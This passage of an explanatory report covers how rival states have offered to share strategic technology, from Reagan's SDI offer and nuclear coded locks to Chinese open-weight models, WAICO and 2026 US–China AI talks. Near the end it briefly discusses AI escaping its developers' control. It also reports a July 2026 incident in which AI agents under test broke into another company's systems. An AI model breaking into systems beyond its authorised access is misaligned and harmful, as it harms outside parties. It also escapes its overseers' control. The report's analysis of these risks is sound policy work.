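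Gorbachev also said that SDI did not worry the Soviet Union militarily, but this is hard to believe because he let the summit fail over SDI a day later. His interpreter, Pavel Palazhchenko, later called space defence a "neuralgic point" for the Soviet side. The danger was probably smaller than Soviet officials feared. SDI's first chief scientist recalled in the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that the programme had produced few if any technical accomplishments by 1986. Reagan might likewise have lost little by agreeing to confine SDI to the laboratory for ten years.

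Reagan's offer to share did little to ease Gorbachev's fear, because the Soviet Union would have received the defence only after both sides had destroyed their missiles, when it would have been least useful. Reagan replied in Geneva that he wanted insurance against cheats and madmen, just as countries had kept their gas masks after agreeing not to use chemical weapons. But Gorbachev was worried about the years before the last missile was gone, when the United States might have a shield and the Soviet Union might not. He had some reason to worry. *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy (Ikle)*, written to advise Weinberger, shows that the Pentagon was pressing in late 1986 for decisions that would allow a deployed system in the mid-1990s.

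There is no sign that the offer slowed Soviet work on missile defence. In May 1987 the Soviet Union launched Polyus, a large test craft for a planned space-based laser weapon, but the craft failed to reach orbit. Engineers had begun the project years earlier, so the launch is not evidence that the offer made the competition worse.

### Applying the seven tests

Reagan's offer was better than Putin's in some respects. Reagan named the recipient, set out an order of events and was willing to sign a treaty. The United States could not have taken back know-how once it had handed it over, but it might have been able to disable a system that it had built and still helped to run.

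The offer does badly on the remaining tests. The United States could not begin delivery because it had nothing yet to share. It would also have lost little by bluffing. Weinberger said that even the promise to wait seven years before deploying "entailed no real cost to the SDI program", because the system would not have been ready sooner. What the Soviet Union would receive changed from one meeting to the next, and checking it would have required the access that worried Carlucci. Because of its timing, the offer left Gorbachev's main fear in place.

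Reagan also lacked the power to carry out his offer alone. Two-thirds of the Senate would have had to approve a treaty, and Congress controlled the budget. It gave SDI $3.5 billion for 1987 after Reagan had asked for $5.35 billion, according to Physics Today.

The United States could have made the promise more believable by first allowing smaller exports, such as the drilling equipment or milk factories that Gorbachev complained it withheld. Allowing these exports would not have reduced the threat from SDI, but it would have shown that the United States could change its export policy for a rival. Reagan instead responded to the complaint with another assurance.

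### Was Reagan sincere?

Reagan probably made the offer sincerely. He repeated it in secret meetings where he had no Soviet or public audience to impress. When Gorbachev proposed in January 1986 to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000, many American officials derided the plan as propaganda, but Reagan welcomed it, according to the National Security Archive. The Heritage Foundation's *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* describes him as a determined nuclear abolitionist. Fischer, in *Nuclear Abolitionism, the Strategic Defense Initiative, and the 1987 Intermediate Nuclear Forces*, finds that Reagan saw his military build-up and his calls for disarmament as consistent.

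Reagan had other motives too. In June 1986 he and Shultz discussed using a treaty to protect SDI from later administrations. But he could have wanted both to preserve the programme and to share it, and the evidence that his offer was a bluff is weak.

Reagan's sincerity could not solve the commitment problem, because someone else would have had to keep the promise. He would leave office in January 1989, and his own staff had told him that SDI could not achieve his aims by then. Suppose Gorbachev had been 95% sure that Reagan was sincere, but had thought there was only a 50% chance that the Senate would approve a sharing treaty and a 50% chance that a later president would carry it out. He would have put the chance of receiving the technology at about 24%, far below the 75% needed in the earlier worked example.

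A signed treaty would have done less than usual to make Reagan's offer credible. His administration was already reinterpreting the ABM Treaty to suit SDI, so Gorbachev could expect a later US government to reinterpret a treaty on sharing. Governments can also leave treaties. Reagan told him in the final session that the United States could withdraw from the ABM Treaty with only six months' notice, and President George W. Bush gave that notice in December 2001.

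Neither side trusted the other much. The deal the two leaders nearly made would have required "an exceptional level of trust", according to the History News Network's *Previously Secret U.S. and Soviet Documents on the 1986 Reagan-Gorbachev Summit* (2006). Reagan was asking Gorbachev for more trust than he was willing to give. He wanted a shield partly because he thought the Soviet Union might cheat, and he believed it was already violating the ABM Treaty with a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia.

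### The treaty of 1987

Fourteen months after Reykjavik, on 8 December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each had sent inspectors to check the other's compliance.

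Reagan's offer to share SDI played no part in the 1987 agreement on intermediate-range missiles. The two leaders had already agreed on much of it at Reykjavik, where they were ready to remove these missiles from Europe and keep 100 warheads each elsewhere. Gorbachev had refused to sign any agreement on the missiles without limits on SDI, but he dropped that condition on 28 February 1987. The physicist Andrei Sakharov had publicly urged him to do so two weeks earlier, arguing that SDI would never work well enough to justify delaying arms reductions. Congress was also limiting SDI by cutting its budget and, later that year, by blocking tests that went beyond the stricter reading of the ABM Treaty.

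Both sides had good reasons to want the missiles gone. American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet territory within minutes, and Soviet SS-20s threatened most of western Europe. Gorbachev also wanted to spend less on weapons. A historian in War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake* credits Reagan's ambition, Nitze's skill with the bureaucracy and Gorbachev's hopes of reducing or abolishing nuclear weapons.

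The dispute over SDI outlasted the treaty. After the Washington summit, Reagan said that he and Gorbachev had resolved it, but Shultz thought the Soviet Union still wanted limits on SDI in return for cuts in long-range weapons (*Reagan, Shultz Debate Summit Results*, The Harvard Crimson, 1987). The Soviet Union dropped that condition in 1989, and in 1991 the two countries signed a treaty reducing those weapons. The United States ended SDI in 1993 without building the shield, so no president had to decide whether to keep Reagan's promise to share it.

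## When have rivals shared technology that makes weapons safer?

Two decades before Reagan offered to share a missile shield that did not exist, the Kennedy administration told the Soviet Union about an existing nuclear safety device, the permissive action link (PAL). A PAL is a coded lock that prevents people from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It does not help its owner win a war, so the United States could describe it to a rival at little risk.

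### How the locks work

The United States developed the locks mainly to control the nuclear weapons it had placed with its allies. By 1960 NATO forces in Europe had large numbers of them, and at some bases a single American sentry stood between an allied pilot and an armed bomb. Kennedy wondered whether these arrangements "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive. Officials wanted locks in case an ally seized a weapon or a disturbed soldier tried to fire one. Kennedy stopped sending more weapons to Europe until there was a plan to lock them. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), issued on 6 June, he committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American forces.

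A PAL stops a weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code, which senior commanders keep elsewhere. The first models were fairly simple electromechanical switches with short codes. Later ones use longer codes and shut down after a few wrong attempts. A six-digit code has a million combinations, so a thief who gets five attempts has a 1 in 200,000 chance of guessing it. Designers also placed later locks deep inside the weapon, so anyone trying to bypass one would probably break the weapon.

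A state gains when its rival's weapons have locks that prevent unauthorised launches, because it is the likely target of those launches. If there were a 0.2% chance each year that a rogue Soviet officer would fire at the United States, the chance over 30 years would be about 5.8%. Soviet locks that stopped nine out of ten such launches would reduce it to about 0.6%, while American locks would not reduce it. The Soviet government could still fire its weapons whenever it chose, so the locks would not weaken its ability to deter an attack.

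During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, four Soviet submarines near Cuba each carried a nuclear torpedo without a coded lock. One officer later said that a captain under pressure from American depth charges ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo for firing.

Locks might also leave a state's surviving weapons useless if an attack killed the leaders who held the codes. This fear can push a state towards other dangerous arrangements. The Soviet Union later built a system known as "dead hand" so that it could retaliate even if its leaders were dead. Rendall and colleagues cite it as a precedent for automating launch decisions.

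### What the United States told the Soviet Union

In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks in a speech at an arms-control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The administration wanted the Soviet Union to learn that the United States was installing them and to consider doing the same. Some accounts also mention private conversations between American and Soviet scientists.

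The political scientist Jeffrey Ding's study, *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), supports only the claim that American officials passed on the general concept of the locks. There is no good public evidence that they handed over hardware or blueprints, and American law tightly restricted the release of information about weapon design. Writers sometimes claim more than this. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, say that the United States shared "basic designs" for the locks and cite Ding, but his study does not support that claim.

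The Soviet Union later fitted coded locks to its missiles. It is unclear how much the American disclosure contributed to this, since Soviet leaders had their own reasons to fear a disobedient officer and already kept many warheads apart from their launchers. In 1971 the two governments signed an agreement to maintain and improve their safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, with each side free to choose its own technology.

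Even a state that has locks may not use them properly. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, said that the Strategic Air Command kept the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977, so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Americans can't settle the question about their own missiles, a foreign government would have even more trouble checking whether its rival used the locks it had described.

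The United States stood to benefit from locks on Soviet weapons whatever the Soviet Union did in return, so it had no reason to delay explaining the idea. Once it had explained the idea, it could not take it back, so the disclosure did not depend on Soviet trust. Because the United States was not asking for restraint in exchange, it avoided the commitment problem that undermined Reagan's offer.

### Safer weapons and larger arsenals

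The Soviet Union kept expanding its arsenal after the disclosure. Outside estimates put its stockpile at about 3,300 warheads in 1962 and about 40,000 in 1986. The locks may well have made an unauthorised launch less likely during those years, but they did not address the main Soviet reason for building more weapons, which was to catch up with the United States.

Some critics argue that sharing safety technology can make competition worse, because a government that thinks its weapons are safe will build more of them and keep them closer to the front. Kennedy's policy in Europe gives this objection some support. He had stopped sending nuclear weapons there because he feared losing control of them, and the plan to fit them with locks removed that obstacle. The number of American nuclear weapons in Europe more than doubled between 1960 and 1971, when it peaked at about 7,300.

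The locks were only one influence, however. NATO also wanted the weapons to offset the large Soviet army, and the total American stockpile began to shrink after 1967 even as the locks improved. The objection is strongest when a government is holding back mainly because it fears an accident. If it intends to build the weapons anyway, locks simply make them less dangerous.

### Ding's four cases

Ding compares the 1962 disclosure with three later American attempts to help nuclear powers make their arsenals safer. He argues that success depends on how complex the technology is. An engineer who hears about a simple device can work out how to build one. A complex device also requires tacit knowledge, which people learn by working together and cannot easily write down. To share that knowledge, scientists from the two countries have to trust each other and talk in detail without revealing how their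 own weapons work.

By the 1990s many scientists in Russia and the United States had that trust. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each side had measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The heads of American and Russian weapons laboratories exchanged visits in 1992, and their governments agreed in 1994 to exchange technical information about warhead safety and security. The exchange lasted until 2005. Scientists worked on storing and monitoring nuclear material, under rules set in advance on what they could discuss. They mostly shared procedures and general techniques rather than designs. It helped that both governments feared theft by a third party.

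China asked the United States for help with locks for its nuclear weapons in the 1990s, but the Clinton administration refused. Modern locks were part of a weapon's electronics, and explaining them could have revealed a good deal about American warheads. American and Chinese laboratories did work together on less sensitive subjects, and in 1998 they demonstrated methods of guarding and accounting for nuclear material at an institute in Beijing. These exchanges stopped after only a few years, when a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead secrets.

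After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States feared that terrorists or rogue officers might obtain a Pakistani nuclear weapon. By 2007 it had spent almost $100 million on helping Pakistan guard its arsenal. The aid included helicopters, night-vision equipment and training, but not locks for the weapons themselves. American officials worried about the legal limits on helping another country with its weapons, while Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their bombs. Pakistan says it has developed its own locks.

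Ding's explanation fits these cases, but politics might explain three of them without any reference to complexity. Russia in the 1990s was short of money and on good terms with the United States, whereas China and Pakistan were more suspicious. Politics does not explain the 1962 disclosure as easily, because it came less than two months after the United States and the Soviet Union had nearly gone to war over Cuba. The simplicity of the early locks probably did matter. Four cases are too few to separate the two explanations, especially since political relations affect how well scientists know each other.

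### Nunn–Lugar

The largest programme of this kind began as the Soviet Union was collapsing. In November 1991 Congress allowed the Defense Department to spend up to $400 million to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, under a law named after the senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. By its own count, the programme helped to deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and destroy more than 900 intercontinental missiles and 33 missile submarines over about two decades. It also helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus to give up the Soviet weapons on their territory, and the last of these warheads left for Russia in 1996.

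These reductions are larger than any that a sharing pledge produced during the Cold War, but the arms race had already ended. The two superpowers had agreed in July 1991 to cut their long-range weapons. Russia could not easily afford to carry out the cuts, and American money made them faster and safer. Russia ended most of the cooperation in 2014, when relations worsened after it annexed Crimea.

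### Which AI safety research rivals could share

AI safety research tries to make AI systems reliable and keep them under human control. Bucknall and colleagues considered four areas of this research in which rival states could cooperate. They asked whether cooperation in each would advance AI capabilities worldwide, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets or give the rival a chance to do harm. Their ratings are as follows:

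| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about AI systems and computing power | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols: agreed procedures and standards | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure: shared software and computers | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
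| Evaluations: tests of what AI systems can do | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are the safest to share because they mostly contain what all parties already know. For example, rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident and what to report about it without discussing how to train a model. Verification methods are also relatively safe to share, because they are usually used to confirm a claim rather than to improve a system. Measuring how much computing power a developer used in training does not make the model any better, but inspectors in a data centre might learn about its hardware and security.

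Evaluations can reveal more. To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers have to bring out its best performance, and the techniques for doing so can also help its users. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which significantly improved results on many tasks. A test of whether a model could help attack a power grid might also require testers to share details of the grid. Tests for false or biased answers carry much less of this risk.

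Shared computers are risky for a different reason, since a rival could use them to train a harmful system. But the partners would be more likely to notice than if the rival had used its own machines.

These ratings are based on expert judgement rather than experiments. Bucknall and colleagues also do not assess how much good each kind of cooperation would do. This matters because the safest area to share may be the least useful. For example, a protocol containing only common knowledge gives away no secrets, but a rival would learn very little from it about controlling a dangerous system.

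Ding's argument about complexity raises the same difficulty. Telling a rival that a certain kind of training produces deceptive models would be like describing the early locks, because the warning is useful without the details. Helping the rival correct its most advanced model would be more like explaining a modern lock, because engineers would have to discuss how each side trains its models, which is the know-how both want to protect.

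American and Chinese scientists have much stronger ties in AI than the two countries' weapons laboratories ever had. They write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have worked with co-authors in China more often than with those in any other foreign country, although most of their papers have no foreign co-author. The two governments have cooperated much less, despite an official dialogue on AI.

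Rivals may also suspect sabotage, as Pakistan did with the locks. A state helping to develop a verification system could hide a flaw in it and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in the open and paying outsiders to find faults. The history of encryption supports this advice. The United States chose its main civilian encryption standard in 2000 through a public contest in which cryptographers from many countries attacked each other's designs, and the winning Belgian design is now used around the world. Documents leaked in 2013 suggested that American intelligence had planted a weakness in a different method, which an international standards body had adopted. Openness makes sabotage harder, but it also gives the result to every state, including those that offered nothing.

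### The common interest in keeping control

A rogue officer mainly endangers the country he aims a missile at, whereas an AI system that escaped its developer's control could threaten everyone, including the state that built it. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligence with its own goals could harm people without being hostile to them, for example by using up resources they need. On this view, no state gains when a rival loses control of such a system. They conclude that joint safety research might succeed even if other measures to prevent a race fail, because it would make the first state to deploy superintelligence more likely to know how to control it.

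The argument is strongest for the worst accidents. A government might welcome a smaller failure that embarrassed its rival or set back its programme, as long as the damage stayed inside the rival's borders, but the damage could spread. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The incident was far from a global catastrophe, but the first harm fell outside the company running the tests.

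Governments also have to believe in the danger before they will act. Governments in 1962 knew what a nuclear explosion could do, but Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A race makes cooperation harder still because it encourages secrecy.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2024 that the United States instead stay well ahead and use part of its lead to make its own systems safe. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China would wait quietly. Even if the plan worked, it would not protect the United States from an accident in a Chinese laboratory before the race ended. A leading state that followed Aschenbrenner's advice would therefore still have a reason to tell its rival how to avoid accidents.

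### Does sharing safety speed up the race?

The comparison with nuclear locks fails in one important respect, because a safety method often makes an AI system more useful, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make AI follow human wishes, but it also helped turn language models into popular products, because a chatbot is more useful when it does what its users ask.

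Safety methods can also speed up a race without improving the system, by removing a reason for caution. In the earlier worked example, B expects 60 if neither side races and 66 if it alone runs a crash programme (76 minus 10 for running it). If the programme also carries a 10% risk of a disaster that would leave B with nothing, B's expected result falls to 0.9 × 76 − 10 = 58.4, so it holds back. If A then shares a method that halves the risk, the result rises to 0.95 × 76 − 10 = 62.2, and B races. Sharing the method has therefore raised the risk of disaster from B's programme from zero to 5%.

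If B does not believe in the danger, it will race anyway, and sharing the same technology cuts the real risk from 10% to 5%, making A safer. The effect of sharing depends on whether fear of an accident is holding the rival back, as it held Kennedy back in Europe, and A may not know whether it is.

A can limit the danger by choosing what to share. For example, it can share warnings about failed methods, which make a rival more careful without making its systems more useful. Tools that monitor an AI system from outside are more like a nuclear lock than training methods are. Bucknall and colleagues think that joint work on testing such tools carries less risk than joint tests of the models themselves. But a government that has a good monitor could deploy a system it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory.

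## What have states offered to share in AI, and has any rival slowed down?

Since 2017 governments have offered AI mostly to customers and developing countries rather than to rivals. China has delivered the most, largely because its companies publish their models. The United States sells to its partners and keeps its best chips from China. No government is known to have slowed a military AI programme in response to any of these offers.

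### Russia as a follower

Putin promised in 2017 to share AI know-how if Russia became a leader in the field, but it hasn't become one. In 2024 the Global AI Index, compiled by the British company Tortoise Media, ranked it 31st of 83 countries. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, President Donald Trump suggested in November 2026 that no other country was close to the United States and China. Russia has therefore never had to keep the promise, and nobody can say whether it would have.

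Russia's later offers have been to work with others who are also behind in AI. In December 2024 Putin announced an AI alliance with partners in BRICS, a group of large non-Western economies that includes China, India and Brazil. The alliance was to link national AI associations, which is much less than sharing know-how.

Sberbank, a state-controlled Russian bank, has come closest to sharing AI with "the entire world". In November 2025 it published the weights of a preview version of GigaChat Ultra, a language model with about 700 billion parameters. But the Chinese company DeepSeek had published a model of similar size almost a year earlier, so few foreign developers needed the Russian one.

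In July 2026 Russia joined the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed. The Russian government accepted the founding agreement by decree that November, according to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). In 2017 Putin had spoken of Russia as a possible future supplier of AI know-how, but it now stands to gain more as a recipient.

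### China's promises to developing countries

China's president, Xi Jinping, announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It encouraged countries to share AI knowledge and make the technology open source, and it opposed using technological monopolies to hold others back. China submitted the same text to a United Nations commission two years later (China 2025). Like Putin, Xi objected to monopoly when his own country depended on others, since the United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China a year before the announcement.

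In the initiative, China did not name anything it would share. It was more specific in September 2024, when it promised in a capacity-building plan to run ten training courses, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. China launched more courses in 2026 for South-East Asian, Central Asian and Arab countries, according to an article published by the World Internet Conference (2026), a Beijing-based organisation.

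Xi went further at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China will provide 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. It will also let 30 countries use MAZU, an AI weather-warning system, and will set up centres for AI applications with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League.

These promises are easier to check than Putin's, because anyone can count the courses and the countries. They are also small. Split equally among 130 developing countries, the training would give each about eight places a year, and a place may mean only a short seminar. With Soviet help in the 1950s, one Chinese institute gained more nuclear physicists than that in half the time.

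Early storm warnings could save many lives, but receiving them doesn't give a country the know-how to build AI. Xi's wording also leaves unclear whether the 30 countries will run MAZU themselves or rely on a service that China can switch off.

### What the WAICO agreement requires

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding WAICO. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called the organisation a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026) reported that WAICO had 38 founding members by November and that China had been the first to ratify the agreement.

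The WAICO agreement does not appear to require members to transfer technology. Magliveras (2026), an international lawyer at the University of the Aegean, went through it article by article, and the functions he lists include no such duty. WAICO is to match supply with demand among its members, help them train people, align their technical standards and encourage joint open-source work. Matching supply with demand comes closest to sharing technology, but it could simply mean introducing Chinese sellers to foreign buyers.

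Article 3 restricts WAICO to civilian AI, so even if it shared everything it had, that would not include the military systems that rivals fear most. It has no inspectors like those the Baruch Plan proposed, and a member can leave with a year's notice.

Other terms make the organisation easy to start but don't guarantee that it will achieve much. The agreement needs only three ratifications to come into force, and Magliveras warns that the organisation could begin with almost no members. Besides annual contributions, it can accept money from companies and individuals and earn revenue from its projects. Клерк.ру reports that both the agreement and the Russian decree took effect on 26 November 2026, although it may have confused the two.

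Veronika Blablová, a specialist quoted in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the Slovak research institute CEIAS, thinks WAICO mostly groups together work that China already does with individual countries. She expects it to widen China's circle of partners, build support for its positions at the United Nations and open markets for Chinese AI. This seems right for now. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that an Iranian official at WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, called for fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models, which suggests that membership did not already provide it.

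The United States is not a member of WAICO, and none of the original 29 signatories belongs to the G7 or the European Union, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*. WAICO is therefore an offer to third countries, and it contains nothing that would reduce the danger an American planner might see in Chinese military AI.

### The models China has already given away

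Chinese companies have shared far more than their government has promised. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that works through problems step by step, on 20 January 2025. It also published papers on its training methods, so it shared some know-how as well as the finished model. Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai have also released the weights of powerful models.

If the Chinese government fell out with a country that used these models, it could stop new releases, but the old copies would keep working. This is the models' main advantage over Rosatom's reactors. The drawback is that nobody can recall a faulty model. Blablová notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than comparable Western ones.

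Chinese companies chose to publish their models before the government endorsed the approach. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, and its founder was defending open source in interviews before the company became famous. The government backed open-source AI in a national policy of August 2025, and the following July Xi called it a "historic opportunity". Companies still choose what to release. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models but did not release those of Qwen3-Max, its largest at the time.

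The government could still overrule them. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports moves in Beijing that might limit the transfer abroad of key data for training Chinese models. Such limits would withhold part of the know-how but leave published weights available. A foreign company that builds on Chinese models therefore can't be sure of getting later versions, though it can keep the one it has.

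The releases might also end for financial reasons. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, points out in the CEIAS collection that a company can't charge much for a model that anyone can download. She doubts that Chinese companies will earn enough to go on competing if they keep giving their models away.

García Herrero describes open weights as a strategy to make Chinese models the world's default and to weaken American companies' prices and market share. A government that wanted to dominate AI could support publishing the weights for the same reason, so publication may not signal peaceful intentions, even though it costs the Chinese companies revenue.

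### How the United States responded to open weights

American officials responded to DeepSeek by trying to compete harder. Trump called its R1 model a "wake-up call" for American industry. His administration's AI plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, encouraged American companies to publish open models, partly to stop foreign ones from becoming the global standard. OpenAI released two the following month, its first open language models since 2019. The Chinese releases may have led a rival to share more, though not to slow down.

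The reason may be that the release revealed how capable a rival was, as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. R1 came close to the best American models of the time, and many people in the United States had assumed that Chinese companies were further behind.

The effect on spending is harder to establish. On 21 January 2025, the day after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI and its partners announced that they would invest up to $500 billion in American data centres, which was too soon to be a response. The big American technology companies kept increasing their investment through the year, but they had been doing so before R1 and had customer demand to meet.

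By November 2026 Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, had said that attacks using AI came from Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to "continue at the frontier", as Frudd reports. His claim about the attacks was too sweeping, since OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. But his argument shows how giving away an open model can add to a security dilemma, because even if China describes the model as a public good, American officials see a tool that any hacker can download.

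### What the United States sells and what it withholds

The United States offers AI to its partners mainly as a product. Under an order Trump signed in July 2025, the American AI Exports Program promotes packages of chips, data storage, models and applications, and helps foreign buyers finance them. The buyers get finished systems and access, much as Rosatom's customers do, and still depend on American suppliers.

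Members of Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, instead cooperate to secure the minerals, chips and computing power that AI needs. They include Japan, South Korea and, since February 2026, India. One aim is to depend less on suppliers, most obviously China, that could use their position as leverage. This may be sensible for the members, but China is likely to see a bloc forming around the United States.

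American offers have also been unreliable. Blablová says the United States briefly required export licences for foreign access to models from Anthropic, an American AI company. She thinks such changes make China look like the steadier partner.

Export controls keep the most advanced American chips from China. The best chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department also moved to stop Chinese companies from renting better chips in other countries' data centres. The new rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* on the news aggregator Head Topics.

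Data centres in Indonesia, a founding member of WAICO, may now find it harder to buy American chips because of how their Chinese customers might use them. A third country in this position may well find Chinese offers more attractive.

Trump has suggested that the United States could sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. Chinese officials may conclude from such an offer that the United States wants to stay well ahead, as their predecessors concluded about the Soviet Union when it sent China a retired missile in 1957.

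States can also try to slow a rival with export controls instead of sharing. If Chinese AI develops more slowly for lack of chips, China has not chosen to hold back, and the slowdown would last only until it could make or smuggle in enough chips.

### Applying the seven tests

| Test | Russia's offers since 2017 | China's training, MAZU and WAICO | Chinese open weights | US exports to partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
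| Does delivery start now? | Barely. Sberbank has published a model | Partly. Courses have begun, but the 5,000 places will take five years | Yes | Yes, as buyers sign contracts |
| Is bluffing costly? | No | Slightly | Publishing costs revenue, but a state seeking dominance might accept that | No. The sellers make money |
| Does the pledge name the item, recipient and date? | No | Yes for training. MAZU has no list of countries, and WAICO is vague | Yes for each model, but nobody has promised the next one | Yes, in each contract |
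| Can the rival check what it receives? | Only the published model | It receives nothing, though it can count the courses | Yes, but not what the companies keep back | It receives nothing |
| Is the gift irrevocable? | The published model is | Training is, but MAZU may not be | Yes | Chips mostly are, but access is not |
| Does the pledger have the domestic power to deliver? | Yes, over state companies | Yes | Companies decide, and the state could stop them | Companies supply the products, and the government can refuse licences |
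| Does it meet the rival's actual fear? | No | No. It covers only civilian AI | Hardly. It narrows the gap but says nothing about military AI | No. It leaves China out |

Chinese open-weight models are more fully delivered and harder to withdraw than the technology in any earlier offer of comparable importance. Baruch and Reagan promised to share technology at a later stage that never came, whereas an American engineer can download a Chinese model today. But the United States already leads in AI by its own account, so it gains much less from a Chinese model than a country without an AI industry does. It fears losing that lead, and free models cannot reassure it about the systems that the Chinese armed forces are building in secret.

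### Signs of restraint in military AI

Spending shows no sign of restraint. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request was the first to give autonomous systems their own section, with $13.4 billion. This figure isn't comparable with the Pentagon's AI figure from around 2017, because it covers many drones and leaves out other uses of AI. China's official defence budget has been growing by about 7% a year, but it doesn't list AI separately, so outsiders couldn't see a cut in AI spending.

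Deployment has sped up. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered it to be able to deploy the latest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. In September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Russia has been using AI in its war against Ukraine. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone that could choose targets by itself. The drone's computer included an American-designed chip, which illustrates how hard it is to keep civilian technology out of weapons.

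The two leading powers, the United States and China, have also declined even modest written limits. In February 2026, at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a non-binding declaration of 20 principles, but neither power did. Both had supported a similar statement in The Hague in 2023, and the United States had supported another in Seoul in 2024. The Dutch defence minister said at the summit that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries.

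Congress might still impose limits on American military AI. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgement and accountability in its use, but neither had passed by late November. No country is known to have opened its military AI programme to foreign inspectors.

### The talks between the United States and China

The strongest evidence of restraint comes from talks that began in the autumn of 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that after Trump and Xi met in Washington that September, the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

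On 10 November Bessent said the two sides would use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They would also set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. This mostly involves sharing safety practices, which requires little trust, as with the nuclear locks.

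Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". If both governments kept to this, each would have accepted a limit on how it uses AI in war, which no sharing pledge has achieved.

So far the evidence for the agreement is mostly American and consists of spoken remarks. China's account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says Xi called for cooperation on safety and for AI to stay under human control, but mentions no agreement on military use. Bessent did not define a "major" action or say how either government could check the other. Human involvement could also be merely formal, for example if an officer approves a hundred targets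 in a minute.

The two governments may also give up little under the agreement. Neither is likely to want a machine to start a war without permission. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden had already agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement is broader, but both armed forces could honour it and still build as many AI weapons as they liked.

Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States had to stay ahead. Trump said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations" for safety, but also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", which is close to what Putin told the schoolchildren in 2017.

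The United States did not soften its chip policy for the talks. The Commerce Department issued its new rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Head Topics reports that it took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes warm exchanges between the leaders but unresolved disputes over chips.

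### Coincidence and effect

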